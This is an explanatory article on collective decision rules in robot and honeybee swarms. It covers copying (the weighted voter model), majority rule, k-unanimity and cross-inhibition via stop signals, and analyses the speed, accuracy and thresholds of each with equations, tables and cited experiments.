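Mukhopadhyay, Mazumdar and Roy (2020) reached the same formula for P(k) in *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents*, using a model in which all agents are always present and supporters of the better opinion update less often. Their update probabilities correspond to 1/(ρA g) and 1/(ρB g) here, up to a common factor.

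If ρA = 1 and ρB = 0.96875, r is about 1.03. With 10 agents, r^(−5) is 0.853, so A wins with probability 1/1.853, or 0.54. That probability rises to 0.83 with 100 agents and to above 0.999 with 500. The table gives the same calculation for easier choices.

| Quality of B (ratio r) | N = 10 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (2.00) | 97% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
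| 0.875 (1.14) | 66% | 97% | 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 0.96875 (1.03) | 54% | 69% | 83% | above 99.9% |

A designer can also use the formula to find how many agents a given accuracy requires. To choose A in 95% of runs from an even start, a group needs about 10 agents at r = 2, 46 at r = 1.14 and 186 at r = 1.03. When the options are close in quality, halving the difference between them roughly doubles the number of agents needed.

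A can win even when it starts in the minority. With r = 2 and only 20% initial support, it wins 75% of the time in a group of 10 and 94% of the time in a group of 20. In a large group, P(k) is close to 1 − r^(−k), so A's chance depends on the number of initial supporters rather than their share. At r = 2, five supporters give A at least a 95% chance of winning, but at r = 1.03 it needs about 95 supporters for the same chance.

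The rule that any initial support suffices therefore holds only in an infinite population, where even a tiny share contains infinitely many agents. In a real group, the first agent to find A may be its only supporter. At r = 2, this agent has about an even chance of eventually converting everyone. At r = 1.03 in a group of 100, its chance is about 3%, compared with 1% if the options were equal. A slightly better option that one agent discovers late will usually lose all its supporters, and copying cannot bring it back.

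Simulations by Valentini and colleagues follow this pattern. They ran each setting 25,000 times, both with the Gillespie algorithm and with simulated agents that travelled between a nest and two sites. In groups of 100 with equal options, A's exit probability rose linearly with its initial share, as in the classic voter model. As the gap in quality widened, the line bent upwards until it resembled a step, so that A won from nearly any start. Enlarging the group had the same effect when ρB was held at 0.875, with the curve going from nearly straight for 10 agents to nearly a step for 500.

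Travel takes time in the agent-based simulations but not in the equations, yet their exit probabilities agreed. The random walk predicts this, since a delay changes when a switch happens but not its direction. Limiting how far away agents could hear each other did not change the accuracy either.

### How long does a decision take?

The mean-field equation also gives an estimate of the consensus time. Starting from an even split and with negligible exploration time, all but one of N agents support A after

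t = g ln(N − 1)/(1/ρB − 1/ρA)

With ρA = 1 and ρB = 0.875, the denominator is 1/7. A group of 100 then takes about 32g and a group of 1,000 about 48g. If the options were equal, the same groups would need about 69g and 693g. A small difference in quality therefore improves the odds and also makes the time grow with the logarithm of N instead of N, so every tenfold increase in group size adds the same amount of time. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues proved this logarithmic growth for the average consensus time of a finite, well-mixed group.

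For two nearly equal options, the estimate can be badly wrong in a small group. With ρB = 0.96875 and 100 agents, it comes to 142g. This is too long, because a group choosing between equal options of quality 1 takes only about 69g, and a bias towards A can only shorten that. In a group of this size, random fluctuations usually produce a consensus before the slow drift towards A does. The estimate stays above the time for equal options until N is about 250, and it becomes useful only in groups much larger than 100. At r = 1.03, small groups are therefore both less accurate and less predictable than the mean-field equation suggests.

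Exploration slows the decision because agents away from the nest neither copy nor persuade anyone. When the options are of similar quality, about g/(g + T) of the group is advertising at any moment, so the consensus time is roughly proportional to g + T. In the 2014 simulations g was 100 and T was 10, so exploration added about a tenth to the consensus time. Valentini and colleagues found the same linear dependence on T/g and recommended keeping exploration (T) short relative to advertising (g). Designers cannot always do this because agents need enough time to judge an option.

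The simulated consensus times grew logarithmically with group size when every agent could hear every other. With a short communication range, small groups were slower than large ones. In a simulated nest of 70 by 50 units, an agent in a group of 10 with a range of 5 units finds a neighbour at most one time in five, and it keeps its opinion when it finds none. In a group of 100, each agent has up to two neighbours on average, so agents miss far fewer chances to switch. Whether adding agents speeds up or slows down a real swarm therefore depends on how crowded it already is. Zakir and colleagues found that copying became slower as well-mixed swarms grew from 50 to 400 agents. Their simulations left out collisions, which would slow a crowded swarm further.

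Speed is the main weakness of the rule. Following a local majority is faster but less accurate, according to Valentini and colleagues.

### Noisy sensors

So far each agent has known the exact quality of its option. To test how much this matters, Valentini and colleagues added random errors to every measurement, with ρA = 1 and ρB = 0.96875. The errors had an average of zero and a standard deviation of up to 0.2, more than six times the true difference of 0.03125. An agent with such a sensor would rank the two sites correctly only slightly more often than by chance. Yet the swarm's exit probability was the same at every noise level, in groups of up to 100. The consensus time also stayed about the same, though it varied slightly more between runs.

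The errors do little harm because advertising time is proportional to the estimate. An agent that rates A at 1.2 advertises it for 20% too long, and one that rates it at 0.8 stops 20% too early. Over many trips, the average advertising time is still ρA g. Agents measure again on each trip, so an overestimate of B affects only one round of advertising.

Any distortion that treats high and low errors differently weakens this protection. Suppose the sensors in the same example cannot report a quality above 1. Half of the readings for A would have exceeded 1, and these now count as exactly 1. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the average estimate falls to 0.92 for A and 0.90 for B. The effective quality ratio drops from 1.03 to 1.02, and a group of 100 would choose A in about 71% of runs instead of 83%. More agents could make up for this loss, but if the distortion reversed the order of the two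 averages, adding agents would make the group settle on B more reliably.

### Copying as a form of learning

Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024), in *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent*, offer another way to understand why the size of the group matters. They treat the whole swarm as one learner that repeatedly tries options and remembers which ones paid off. The share of agents that support an option plays the part of the probability with which the learner tries it next. In their version, all agents reconsider at every step, and they signal more often for better options instead of for longer. If v is the average quality across the population, A's share changes by

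dx/dt = x(ρA − v)/v

This is a form of the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a type with above-average fitness spreads. The equations of the 2014 model reduce to it when exploration takes much longer than advertising and time is counted in trips.

Soma and colleagues proved that an infinite swarm of this kind changes its shares exactly as a particular reinforcement-learning algorithm does on average. In a swarm of N agents, each agent's visit is one trial and moves the shares by an amount proportional to 1/N. A small swarm therefore resembles a learner that adjusts its preferences sharply after a few trials, so early bad luck can lead it to abandon a good option permanently.

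Soma and colleagues illustrated this with ten options whose qualities ranged between 0 and 1 and were measured with errors. Small swarms often agreed on an inferior option, while swarms of 500 nearly always found the best. These settings were arbitrary, so the 500 figure does not transfer to other problems. A typical bee swarm has roughly 200 to 500 active scouts, but the similarity means little because real scouts do more than copy.

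In their simulations, swarms with neighbourhoods of five or more behaved much like well-mixed ones. With a single neighbour, an option's quality had no effect, because an agent that hears only one signal copies it however weak it is. The 2014 model is less vulnerable to this problem, since supporters of A also reconsider less often.

Soma and colleagues tried three variants in which agents considered a neighbour's quality estimate before switching, and all three found the best option sooner than blind copying did. In Parker's simulations, a similar comparison between sites had brought no improvement. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the agents, the tasks and the rules for switching all differed. Soma's variants also require agents to send each other numbers, whereas a weighted voter needs to send only the name of its option.

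### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee that a large group finds A depends on assumptions about how the agents behave, the first of which is that they advertise honestly. Quality enters the equations only through the time agents spend advertising, and the rule includes no check that this time matches the quality of their option. If every supporter of B, whose quality is 0.96875, exaggerated by 4%, they would advertise for longer than supporters of A, and a sufficiently large group would settle on B.

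Agents must also at least agree on which option is better. If some agents rate everything twice as highly as others do, A keeps its advantage because these agents spend longer on both options, but they also gain influence. *Reality Inspired Voter Models* describes a variant of the classic voter model in which voters differ in how readily they change their minds, and a few very slow ones can bring the whole group to the opinion they started with. In a small swarm, it therefore matters which option the agents who give higher ratings happen to support first.

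Disagreement about which option is better is more serious. Suppose half the agents rate A at 1 and B at 0.5, and the other half do the reverse. With negligible exploration time, the mean-field equations have a stable even split, in which two thirds of each half support their own favourite. No consensus is stable, and a large group stays divided for a very long time.

Errors in measurement must average out, as the example of the limited sensor shows. The agents must also mix well enough for a poll of neighbours to reflect the opinions being advertised across the nest. An extreme case of poor mixing is the classic voter model on a star, where one central agent is connected to all the others and they are connected only to it. If the central agent supports B and all the others support A, B still wins half the time, however many agents surround the centre. A robot that sits where all the others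 pass could have a similar influence. Most failures of mixing are milder and mainly slow the decision.

Finally, every change of opinion must come from copying a peer whose message arrives intact. Zakir and colleagues found that when 52% of the floor was red, copying produced a stable majority for red only if no more than about 5% of updates were asocial, meaning they did not reflect peers' opinions. Their robots made asocial updates by adopting the colour of the tile beneath them, which slightly favoured red. Stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, can do similar damage. In *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities* (2022), four stubborn agents, two for each option, were enough to unsettle a swarm of 96 robots.

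## What changes when agents follow the local majority?

Copying one random neighbour leads a large group to the better option from almost any start, but it is slow. Agents that adopt the majority opinion among several neighbours usually agree sooner. However, if initial support for the better option is below a threshold, the group settles on the worse one.

### Majority rule for equal options

Physicists first studied both majority rule and the voter model with options of equal quality. In the model in Krapivsky and Redner's *Dynamics of Majority Rule in Two-State Interacting Spins Systems* (2003), an odd number of randomly chosen agents meet at each step, and all of them adopt the majority opinion in that group.

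Suppose meetings have three members and a share x of a large population supports A. All three members leave a meeting supporting A if at least two arrived supporting it, which has probability 3x²(1 − x) + x³. If everyone attends one meeting per round, 60% support for A grows to 65% after one round, then to 72%, 80%, 90% and 97%. Galam (2025), in *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics*, puts the time to agreement at fewer than 12 rounds unless the initial split is within one percentage point of even.

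In a finite group, the side that starts smaller can still win by chance. If k of N agents start with A, Krapivsky and Redner's formula for meetings of three gives the probability that A wins as the chance of getting at most k − 2 heads in N − 3 fair coin tosses. With 60 supporters among 100 agents, A wins about 98% of the time, compared with 60% in the classic voter model.

Following the local majority also makes the decision much faster. If each agent updates once per unit of time on average, a group of N agents that starts evenly split reaches consensus in a mean time of about 2 ln N. A group of 1,000 therefore needs roughly 14 updates per agent, compared with 693 under the classic voter model.

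When agents follow the local majority, the group settles on the option most of them favoured at the start, regardless of its quality, so something else has to favour the better option. In the load-carrying robot teams of Montes de Oca and colleagues, shorter travel time did this. Valentini and colleagues used the time agents spend advertising an option instead.

### Adding quality

In 2015, Valentini and colleagues described 100 Kilobots that alternated between exploring and advertising, like agents in the weighted voter model. At the end of the advertising phase, a robot recorded its neighbours' opinions, added its own and adopted the majority opinion. In a tie it kept its own opinion. Only that robot could change its opinion at this point, whereas in the classic majority rule every member of a group adopts the group's majority opinion.

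Let G be the size of the group of opinions, including the agent's own, and let s be A's share among the advertising agents. In a group of three, a supporter of B switches only if both neighbours support A, which has probability pBA = s². A supporter of A switches with probability pAB = (1 − s)². For any G, a supporter of B switches if at least m of its G − 1 neighbours support A, where m is the smallest whole number above G/2:

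pBA = Σ C(G − 1, i) sⁱ (1 − s)^(G − 1 − i), summed from i = m to G − 1

Here C(G − 1, i) is the number of ways to pick i neighbours out of G − 1. Swapping s and 1 − s gives pAB.

The mean-field equations for the advertisers, DA and DB, are those of the weighted voter model. The equations for the explorers become

dEA/dt = (1 − pAB) DA/(ρA g) + pBA DB/(ρB g) − EA/T

dEB/dt = pAB DA/(ρA g) + (1 − pBA) DB/(ρB g) − EB/T

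In the first of these, the terms count supporters of A who stay with A, supporters of B who switch to A, and explorers who return to the nest. Adding the equation for DA gives the growth of A's total support, x = DA + EA. For groups of three, with D = DA + DB, it simplifies to

dx/dt = D s(1 − s)[s/ρB − (1 − s)/ρA]/g

Under copying, the square bracket would be 1/ρB − 1/ρA, which is positive whenever A is better. Under majority rule it depends on s, and it is zero at

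s = ρB/(ρA + ρB)

If the qualities are 1 and 0.5, this balance lies where A has one third of the support. B then has twice as many advertisers as A, and each of them reconsiders twice as often, so supporters of B reconsider four times as often in total. But a supporter of B meets two supporters of A with probability 1/9, while a supporter of A meets two supporters of B with probability 4/9, so switches in the two directions are equally frequent. Above one third, A's support grows, and below one third it shrinks, so the balance is unstable and both unanimous states are stable.

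The one-third threshold is a share of the advertisers. Supporters of A spend more of each cycle advertising, so they make up a smaller share of the whole swarm than of the advertisers. With the robots' exploration and advertising times, the balance that Valentini and colleagues derived in 2016 corresponds to a threshold of about 26% of all robots. If exploration took no time, every robot would be advertising and the threshold would be one third of the swarm.

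### Why larger groups favour the early leader

The next table shows whether agents choose better when they hear more opinions. It gives A's share among advertisers at the unstable balance, calculated by setting the flows between A and B equal. A smaller share means a larger basin of attraction for A.

| Group size G | B has quality 0.5 | B has quality 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 47.4% |
| 4 | 41% | 48.7% |
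| 5 | 38% | 48.1% |
| 6 | 43% | 48.9% |
| 7 | 40% | 48.5% |
| 9 | 42% | 48.7% |
| 25 | 45% | 49.3% |

In one example, A has quality 1, B has quality 0.5, and 40% of the swarm's advertisers support A. B has one and a half times as many advertisers as A, and they reconsider twice as often, so three supporters of B reconsider for every supporter of A who does. In groups of three, a supporter of A who reconsiders switches 36% of the time and a supporter of B 16% of the time. A gains because three times 16% is 48%, which is more than 36%. In groups of 25, the rates are 79% and 11%, so A loses, since three times 11% is only 33%.

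An agent that polls many neighbours can tell quite reliably which opinion leads among the advertisers, but learns little else. With a small poll, the agent often gets this wrong, so a trailing option wins some local majorities. Because supporters of B reconsider more often, A gains more members from these errors than it loses. As G grows, the errors disappear and the threshold approaches one half, regardless of the quality ratio.

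Group size matters less when the options are close in quality, because the threshold is then near one half even for groups of three. Larger groups still speed up the decision, but in the 2016 model each doubling of the number of neighbours increased the speed by only about half as much as the previous doubling.

### Even-sized groups and ties

Groups of four have a higher threshold than groups of three or five. A robot in a group of four keeps its opinion in a two-two tie, so it switches only if all three neighbours disagree. At 40% support for A, the chance that a supporter of A switches falls from 36% in groups of three to 22% in groups of four, while the chance for a supporter of B falls from 16% to 6%. Fewer switches slow the decision. The drop is proportionally larger for switches to the option with less support, because three neighbours rarely all support it. A would therefore gain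 support in groups of three but lose it in groups of four.

In 2015, Valentini and colleagues left open whether a random tie-breaker would help. Galam shows that when the options are equal, a group of four that settles ties with a fair coin behaves exactly like a group of three. When the qualities are 1 and 0.5, adding the coin to the mean-field equations lowers the threshold for groups of four from 41% to about 30%, which is below the threshold for groups of three. This happens because supporters of B, the worse option, face twice as many ties in total as supporters of A, and so lose twice as many members through coin tosses.

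A tie-breaker that always favours the same option is far more powerful. In *Minority Opinion Spreading in Random Geometry*, Galam (2002) modelled a public debate about a reform where every tied group turns against the reform because its members are in doubt. The reform needs more than 77% initial support to win in groups of four, and about 65% in groups of six. Groups with an odd number of members never tie, so their threshold stays at one half. With a mixture of group sizes from one to six, a reform that starts with 70% support loses all of it in 11 rounds. If ties in groups of four always favour the reform instead, 23% initial support is enough for it to win.

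Galam applies the model to the Irish vote against the Treaty of Nice, but only as an illustration, not a test. The arithmetic alone gives robot designers reason for caution, because a line of code that breaks ties in favour of "option 1" can shift the threshold more than a twofold difference in quality does.

### The experiments with 100 Kilobots

Valentini and colleagues ran the site-selection test in two settings. Each robot could use the opinions of at most 4 neighbours in one and 24 in the other, so groups had up to 5 or 25 robots, including the robot itself. Each setting had ten runs of 90 minutes, and every run began with 50 robots favouring each site. Each robot sent a random identification number with its opinion so that its neighbours would not count it twice.

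The swarm took about 60 minutes to reach a 90% majority for A with groups of up to 25 robots, and about 70 minutes with groups of up to 5. Actual group sizes differed less than the limits did, because a robot seldom had 24 others within range. In one extra run per setting, the average group had 8.6 members under the higher limit and 4.4 under the lower one.

Ten minutes is a modest effect, and the evidence for it is not strong. In the 2016 analysis, the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, at 55 to 69 minutes for the larger groups and 66 to 80 for the smaller ones. The test for a difference in growth rates barely reached significance (p = 0.047), but the direction of the effect agrees with the mean-field model.

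All 20 runs ended with a large majority for A, although the robots had no information about quality at first. Each robot began as if its own site had quality 1, and supporters of B began advertising for less time only after a first trip. About 0.7 robots per run broke down, but this made no difference to the outcome.

These experiments show that the rule works on cheap, unreliable machines, but they reveal little about its threshold. According to the equations, the threshold is about 38% of advertisers supporting A for groups of five and 42% for groups of nine, so an even start favored A in both settings. Testing the threshold would require runs that start with, say, 20 or 30 supporters of A.

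### How much faster, and how much less accurate?

The robots never ran the weighted voter model, so the comparison with majority rule comes from mathematics and simulation. In the 2015 mean-field model, majority rule in groups of three was 1.61 times as fast as copying in the robots' setting, and up to a thousand times as fast in other settings. It was slower than copying when the starting point was close to the threshold, because gains and losses nearly cancel there.

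The growth equation explains why the gain was so small for the robots. With qualities 1 and 0.5 and an even split among advertisers, the square bracket is 0.5 under majority rule and 1 under copying, so majority rule starts at half the speed. It catches up when A has two thirds of the advertisers and is twice as fast near consensus on A. In general, majority rule is r/(r − 1) times as fast near that consensus, or about 100 times as fast when r = 1.01. This is because copying then produces almost no drift toward A, while a majority still attracts more supporters.

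Part of the apparent speed comes from groups quickly agreeing on the wrong option. Valentini and colleagues measured the time to consensus on either option, so when a group started below the threshold, they were comparing a quick decision for B with a slow decision for A.

The thousandfold figure also applies to an infinite swarm. For their 2016 paper, Valentini and colleagues simulated swarms of 100 agents with groups of five, using 25,000 runs per setting for majority rule. Majority rule was 1.89 times as fast as copying in the robots' setting and up to 20 times as fast when ρB was 0.99. The gap is narrower than in an infinite swarm because chance fluctuations speed up copying in a finite group.

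Accuracy depended on how many supporters A had at the start. When A began with fewer than 50 of the 100 supporters, copying was generally more accurate than majority rule. When A began with more than 50, the two rules were equally accurate, except on the hardest choice, where majority rule did better. Valentini and colleagues conclude that majority rule is nearly as accurate as copying if the designer can start the swarm near an even split.

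A calculation for groups of three shows how far this holds. If exploration takes no time and k of N agents support A, the odds that the next switch goes towards A are r(k − 1)/(N − k − 1), whereas under copying they are always r. With the majority-rule odds, Krapivsky and Redner's derivation gives the same result as before, except that the coin is biased. A's chance of winning is the probability of getting at most k − 2 heads in N − 3 tosses, where the probability of heads on each toss is ρB/(ρA + ρB). The table gives A's chance from an even start.

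| Quality of B (ratio r) | Copying, N = 100 | Majority of three, N = 100 | Copying, N = 500 | Majority of three, N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (2.00) | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 0.875 (1.14) | 99.9% | 75% | above 99.9% | 93% |
| 0.96875 (1.03) | 83% | 56% | above 99.9% | 64% |

The conclusion holds for the robots' easy choice, where majority rule does no harm. But majority rule does a lot of harm when the options are closer in quality, even if the group starts evenly split. The table leaves out exploration time. Including it would help A somewhat, because A's supporters would then be overrepresented among the advertisers.

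Majority rule did well on the hardest choice because it preserves an initial lead, and the better option, A, started with one. With ρB = 0.99 and 60 of 100 agents starting with A, majority rule in groups of three picks A about 98% of the time and copying about 71%. If 40 agents start with A instead, majority rule picks it about 2% of the time and copying about 52%.

### Rules with an adjustable threshold

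Copying and majority rule are two points on a scale. Reina, Njougouo and colleagues (2023), in *Studying speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision-making*, connect them with one parameter, the pooling error α. Their agents vote more often for better options. If a share v of the votes goes to the option an agent does not support, the agent adopts it with probability

½ − ½(1 − 2v)^α if v is at most ½, and ½ + ½(2v − 1)^α if v is larger

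At α = 0, the agent always follows the majority of votes. At α = 1, the probability is v, as in the weighted voter model. Values in between describe agents that hear only some of their neighbours or miscount them. As α grows far beyond 1, agents switch at random.

The outcome in a large, well-mixed group depends on how α compares with the quality ratio r. If α is below 1/r, both unanimous states are stable and B can win. If α is between 1/r and r, A wins from any start that includes some of its supporters. If α is above r, the group stays split. Reina and colleagues checked this with 500 simulated agents, qualities of 1 and 0.9, and 20% initial support for A. The group settled on B when α was below 0.9, settled on A when α was between 0.9 and about 1.11, and stayed split when α was larger.

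Some imprecision in counting votes therefore protects a group from its early errors. At r = 2, any α between 0.5 and 2 removes the threshold. At r = 1.05, the range shrinks to between 0.95 and 1.05, so for hard choices the agents' rule must be very close to plain copying. Reina and colleagues also found that groups decided faster at lower values of α.

Under the k-unanimity rule, an agent remembers the last k opinions it has encountered and switches only when all k favour the same other option. Scheidler, Brutschy and colleagues tested the rule in three sets of experiments in which robots had to find the shorter of two paths (*The k-unanimity rule for self-organized decision-making in swarms of robots*, 2016). According to *The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms*, its main benefit is that the designer can adjust speed and accuracy by changing k. Physicists study a similar model, the q-voter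 model, in which an agent changes its opinion when q random neighbours all hold the opposite one (*Threshold q-voter model*, 2018).

With k = 1 the rule is copying. With k = 2, an agent switches under the same condition as in a majority group of three, and with k = 3 under the same condition as in a group of four that keeps its opinion in a tie. If agents advertise in proportion to quality, poll k neighbours at the end of each advertising phase and spend almost no time exploring, the balance lies at

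s = 1/(1 + r^(1/(k − 1)))

At r = 2, this is 33% for k = 2, 41% for k = 3 and 46% for k = 5, so a larger k makes it harder for a minority to grow.

From an even start, however, a larger k can help the better option. Suppose exploration takes much longer than advertising and r = 2. An evenly split swarm then has twice as many advertisers for A as for B at any moment. A single encounter is twice as likely to favour A as B, and three encounters in a row are eight times as likely to be all for A as all for B. Whether a larger k helps the better option depends on whether agents already hear about that option more often when the decision begins.

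### When is the threshold worth accepting?

Majority rule suits a swarm when time is short, the options differ clearly, and the designer can set the robots' initial opinions. The Kilobots met all three conditions because their batteries last a few hours, one site was twice as good as the other, and they began evenly split. For them, the model predicts that majority rule almost doubles the speed of the decision without reducing accuracy. Small groups with an odd number of robots are the safest choice in that case. If the robots are crowded, the designer can limit how many messages each one counts.

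The majority rule works poorly when agents discover the options as they go. In groups of three, a single supporter of a newly found site can never win anyone over, because a listener must hear two supporters to switch. If exploration takes no time, A wins in only about 0.1% of runs, even when 20 of 100 agents support it and it has twice the quality of the alternative. With copying, A would win in more than 99.9%.

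When the options are close in quality, the choice of rule depends on how much an error matters. If B is 97% as good as A, a fast decision may well matter more than avoiding an occasional wrong choice. If the small difference is important, the designer can use copying or add agents. To choose A in 95% of runs from an even start, majority rule in groups of three needs about 26 agents at r = 2, 610 at r = 1.14 and 10,700 at r = 1.03. Copying needs about 10, 46 and 186 agents at the same values of r.

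## How does inhibition settle a choice between nearly equal options?

When two options are almost equally good, a group that relies on copying takes a long time to settle on one, and a group that uses majority rule often settles on the worse one. That mistake may not matter much. A bee swarm would do well in either of two similar cavities, but it can lose its queen if it splits between them, and it uses up its honey while it deliberates. Cross-inhibition helps a group settle by stopping some agents from promoting their option. An agent that hears a conflicting opinion gives up its own and becomes uncommitted, and others can recruit it only while it is uncommitted.

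### Stop signals in bee swarms

The idea comes from the stop signal, which one scout bee uses to interrupt another's waggle dance. She butts the dancer with her head and vibrates for about a fifth of a second. A single signal seldom has an immediate effect, but a dancer that receives several becomes more likely to quit. Foraging bees use the same signal to discourage trips to dangerous food sources.

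In experiments published in 2012, a team studied these signals in nine swarms. In close-up recordings of 40 dancers, 23 received a total of 109 signals and stopped dancing, on average, about 36 seconds after the signals began. In another 109 dances, most signals came near the end, even when the dance was long. The team concluded that the signals helped to end the dances. If signals and endings had simply both become more likely as a dance went on, long dances should have had many signals midway.

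The team tested who was stopping whom by offering two swarms, one at a time, a choice between two identical nest boxes on an island without natural cavities. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own. Scouts probably did not rely on the paint to identify rivals, because in the earlier recordings they had also signalled to unmarked dancers. They may recognize a rival by her smell or by the location her dance indicates.

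In two further swarms with only one box to consider, 26% of dancers received stop signals during deliberation, compared with 66% in the swarms with two boxes. The pattern changed once scouts began piping, which shows that they have sensed a quorum. From then on, dancers in the two-box swarms received 185 signals from scouts of the other colour and 210 from scouts of their own, roughly in line with the number of scouts of each colour. Most dancers in the one-box swarms now received signals too. The team proposes that these later signals shut down recruitment so that all the scouts are with the swarm when it takes off.

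These observations show that scouts aim their signals at rivals while the choice is open, though only two swarms had a choice of boxes. The team recorded natural signals without blocking or adding any, so they could not test whether a swarm would stay deadlocked without the signals. The claim about deadlock rests on their mathematical model, in which they compared three rules for two equal sites. In the model, the swarm settles into an even split if scouts convert each other directly and also sometimes abandon a site unprompted. The same happens if scouts stop every dancer they meet, including those dancing for their own site. If they stop only rivals, and do so often enough, the even split becomes unstable and one site wins.

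The discovery also complicates the older account of how dissent fades, in which each scout's dances shorten on their own. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016), in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, point out that growing contact with rivals would also shorten dances over time, so stop signals may cause some of the decline.

### How a lead grows

The simplest model of cross-inhibition leaves out discovery and abandonment. Let xA and xB be the shares of a large, well-mixed group that are committed to A and B, and let u = 1 − xA − xB be the uncommitted share. Committed agents send messages at a rate proportional to the quality of their option, and uncommitted agents are silent. Then

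dxA/dt = ρA u xA − ρB xA xB

dxB/dt = ρB u xB − ρA xA xB

The first term in each equation is the rate at which supporters recruit uncommitted agents. The second is the rate at which supporters hear the rival opinion and become uncommitted.

If both options have the same quality ρ, subtracting one equation from the other gives

d(xA − xB)/dt = ρ u (xA − xB)

Any lead grows as long as some agents are uncommitted. Suppose 60 of 100 agents support A and 40 support B. When the two camps meet, inhibition makes equal numbers on each side uncommitted, say ten each, which leaves 50 for A and 30 for B. The 20 uncommitted agents then hear five messages for A for every three for B. If they all join a side in those proportions, the camps will have 62.5 and 37.5 members on average, so A's lead will have grown from 20 to 25.

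When the group is evenly split, the flows balance only if a third of the group is committed to each option and a third is uncommitted. This balance is unstable. Near it, a small lead grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 3/ρ units of time, so a lead of one percentage point grows to ten in about 7/ρ. Larger groups start with smaller chance leads, but exponential growth soon makes up for that. Zakir and colleagues found that with inhibition, unlike with copying, decision time stayed nearly constant as their simulated swarms grew.

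The same process can preserve a mistake. Suppose nearly everyone supports B, the worse option. Each supporter of A then adds to A's support at a rate of ρA u, which is close to zero because hardly anyone is uncommitted. Inhibition removes each supporter of A at a rate of almost ρB, so A's support shrinks however good A is. Agreement on B is therefore stable, as is agreement on A. Under copying, A's few supporters would multiply. *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities* (2022) describes simulations that began with agreement on the worse option. Groups using the weighted voter model soon overturned that agreement, but groups using cross-inhibition rarely did so in a reasonable time unless the options differed clearly or many agents were stubborn.

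### Where the threshold lies

Between the two stable states there is an unstable balance, at which gains equal losses for both options:

ρA u = ρB xB and ρB u = ρA xA

Dividing the first equation by the second gives

xB/xA = (ρA/ρB)² = r²

Quality counts twice because supporters of the better option both recruit and inhibit more often. If A has quality 1 and B has quality 0.5, the two options balance when 1/7 of the group supports A, 4/7 supports B and 2/7 is uncommitted. A then gains 1 × 2/7 × 1/7 = 2/49 of the group per unit of time and loses 0.5 × 1/7 × 4/7, which is also 2/49. B gains and loses 4/49.

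The weighted voter model has no such threshold, and for majority rule in groups of three, the ratio at the balance point is r instead of r². The next table compares the three rules using solutions to their mean-field equations for r = 2, assuming that every agent starts out supporting one of the options and that exploration takes no time.

| Initial support for A | Copying | Majority of three | Cross-inhibition |
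|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A wins | B wins | B wins |
| 20% | A wins | B wins | B wins |
| 25% | A wins | B wins | A wins |
| 30% | A wins | B wins | A wins |
| 40% | A wins | A wins | A wins |

A loses if it starts with 20% support, even though it then has exactly a quarter as many supporters as B, which is the ratio r². The two sides balance at this ratio only when 2/7 of the group is uncommitted. If everyone starts committed, A's supporters have nobody to recruit at first, and A needs about 23% to win. If 90% of the group starts uncommitted, A needs only about 5% of the committed agents, because its supporters recruit from this large pool twice as fast as B's do. A group is therefore much more likely to find the better option if most of its members start uncommitted than if they all start committed.

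When the options are close in quality, cross-inhibition's advantage over majority rule almost disappears. At r = 1.05, with everyone committed at the start, the threshold is about 48% for cross-inhibition and 49% for majority rule. A small group that starts evenly split can easily cross either threshold by chance.

The comparison also depends on how agents express quality. Supporters of A advertise for longer and reconsider less often in the equations for copying and majority rule, whereas in those for cross-inhibition they send more messages, each of which can either recruit or inhibit. Bees recruit and inhibit with separate signals, and the 2012 experiments led modellers to treat the strength of the stop signal as independent of a site's quality. If every supporter inhibits rivals at the same rate σ, the conditions for balance become ρA u = σxB and ρB u = σxA, and the ratio falls from r²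 to r. The wider basin of attraction for A therefore comes from making inhibition depend on quality, which a robot does automatically if it uses one message both to recruit and to inhibit.

### When to wait and when to choose

A tie between two good sites calls for a quick choice, but a tie between two poor ones may be worth prolonging in case scouts find something better. Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, showed that a swarm can do both without changing its rule. Several of them had taken part in the 2012 study, and they analysed a fuller version of its model:

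dxA/dt = vA u − xA/vA + vA u xA − σ xA xB

with a matching equation for B. Here vA is the quality of site A on a scale with no upper limit. From left to right, the terms stand for scouts that discover the site on their own, scouts that abandon it unprompted, scouts recruited by dances, and scouts silenced by stop signals. Scouts discover and recruit to good sites faster and abandon them more slowly.

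For two sites of equal quality v, subtracting the equation for B gives

d(xA − xB)/dt = (vu − 1/v)(xA − xB)

A lead grows only if recruitment per supporter, vu, exceeds abandonment, 1/v, so the uncommitted share u must be larger than 1/v². Stop signals do not appear in this condition because they remove the same number of scouts from each side. They help indirectly, by stopping dancers on both sides and so enlarging the pool of uncommitted scouts from which the leading side can recruit.

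The critical strength of inhibition follows from setting u = 1/v². Each site then has a share of (1 − 1/v²)/2, recruitment cancels abandonment, and discovery must balance the stop signals. Solving for σ gives

σ* = 4v³/(v² − 1)²

for v above 1. The critical value is 8.6 for v = 1.5, 3.6 for v = 2, 1.7 for v = 3 and 0.87 for v = 5. The better the two sites are, the less inhibition a swarm needs to break the tie. At v = 1 or below, no amount of inhibition is enough. One sentence in the paper's introduction gives the relation the other way round, but the equation and the simulations agree with the values here.

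In the model with σ = 2, if both sites have quality 2, the swarm settles with 41% of scouts committed to each and 19% uncommitted, below the 25% at which a lead could grow. If both have quality 4, the even split is unstable, and the swarm ends with 78% for one site and 16% for the other. If a decision required 60% of the scouts, the swarm would choose in the second case and keep waiting in the first. Pais and colleagues call this value sensitivity, because the outcome depends on the quality of the options as well as the difference between them. In their simulation of two equally poor sites, the deadlock lasted until scouts found a third, better site, which the swarm then chose.

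Pais and colleagues note that their model agrees with the five-box experiment, in which most swarms chose the large box. This supports the model only slightly, because the scouts' weak dancing for the small boxes could by itself have given the swarms enough time.

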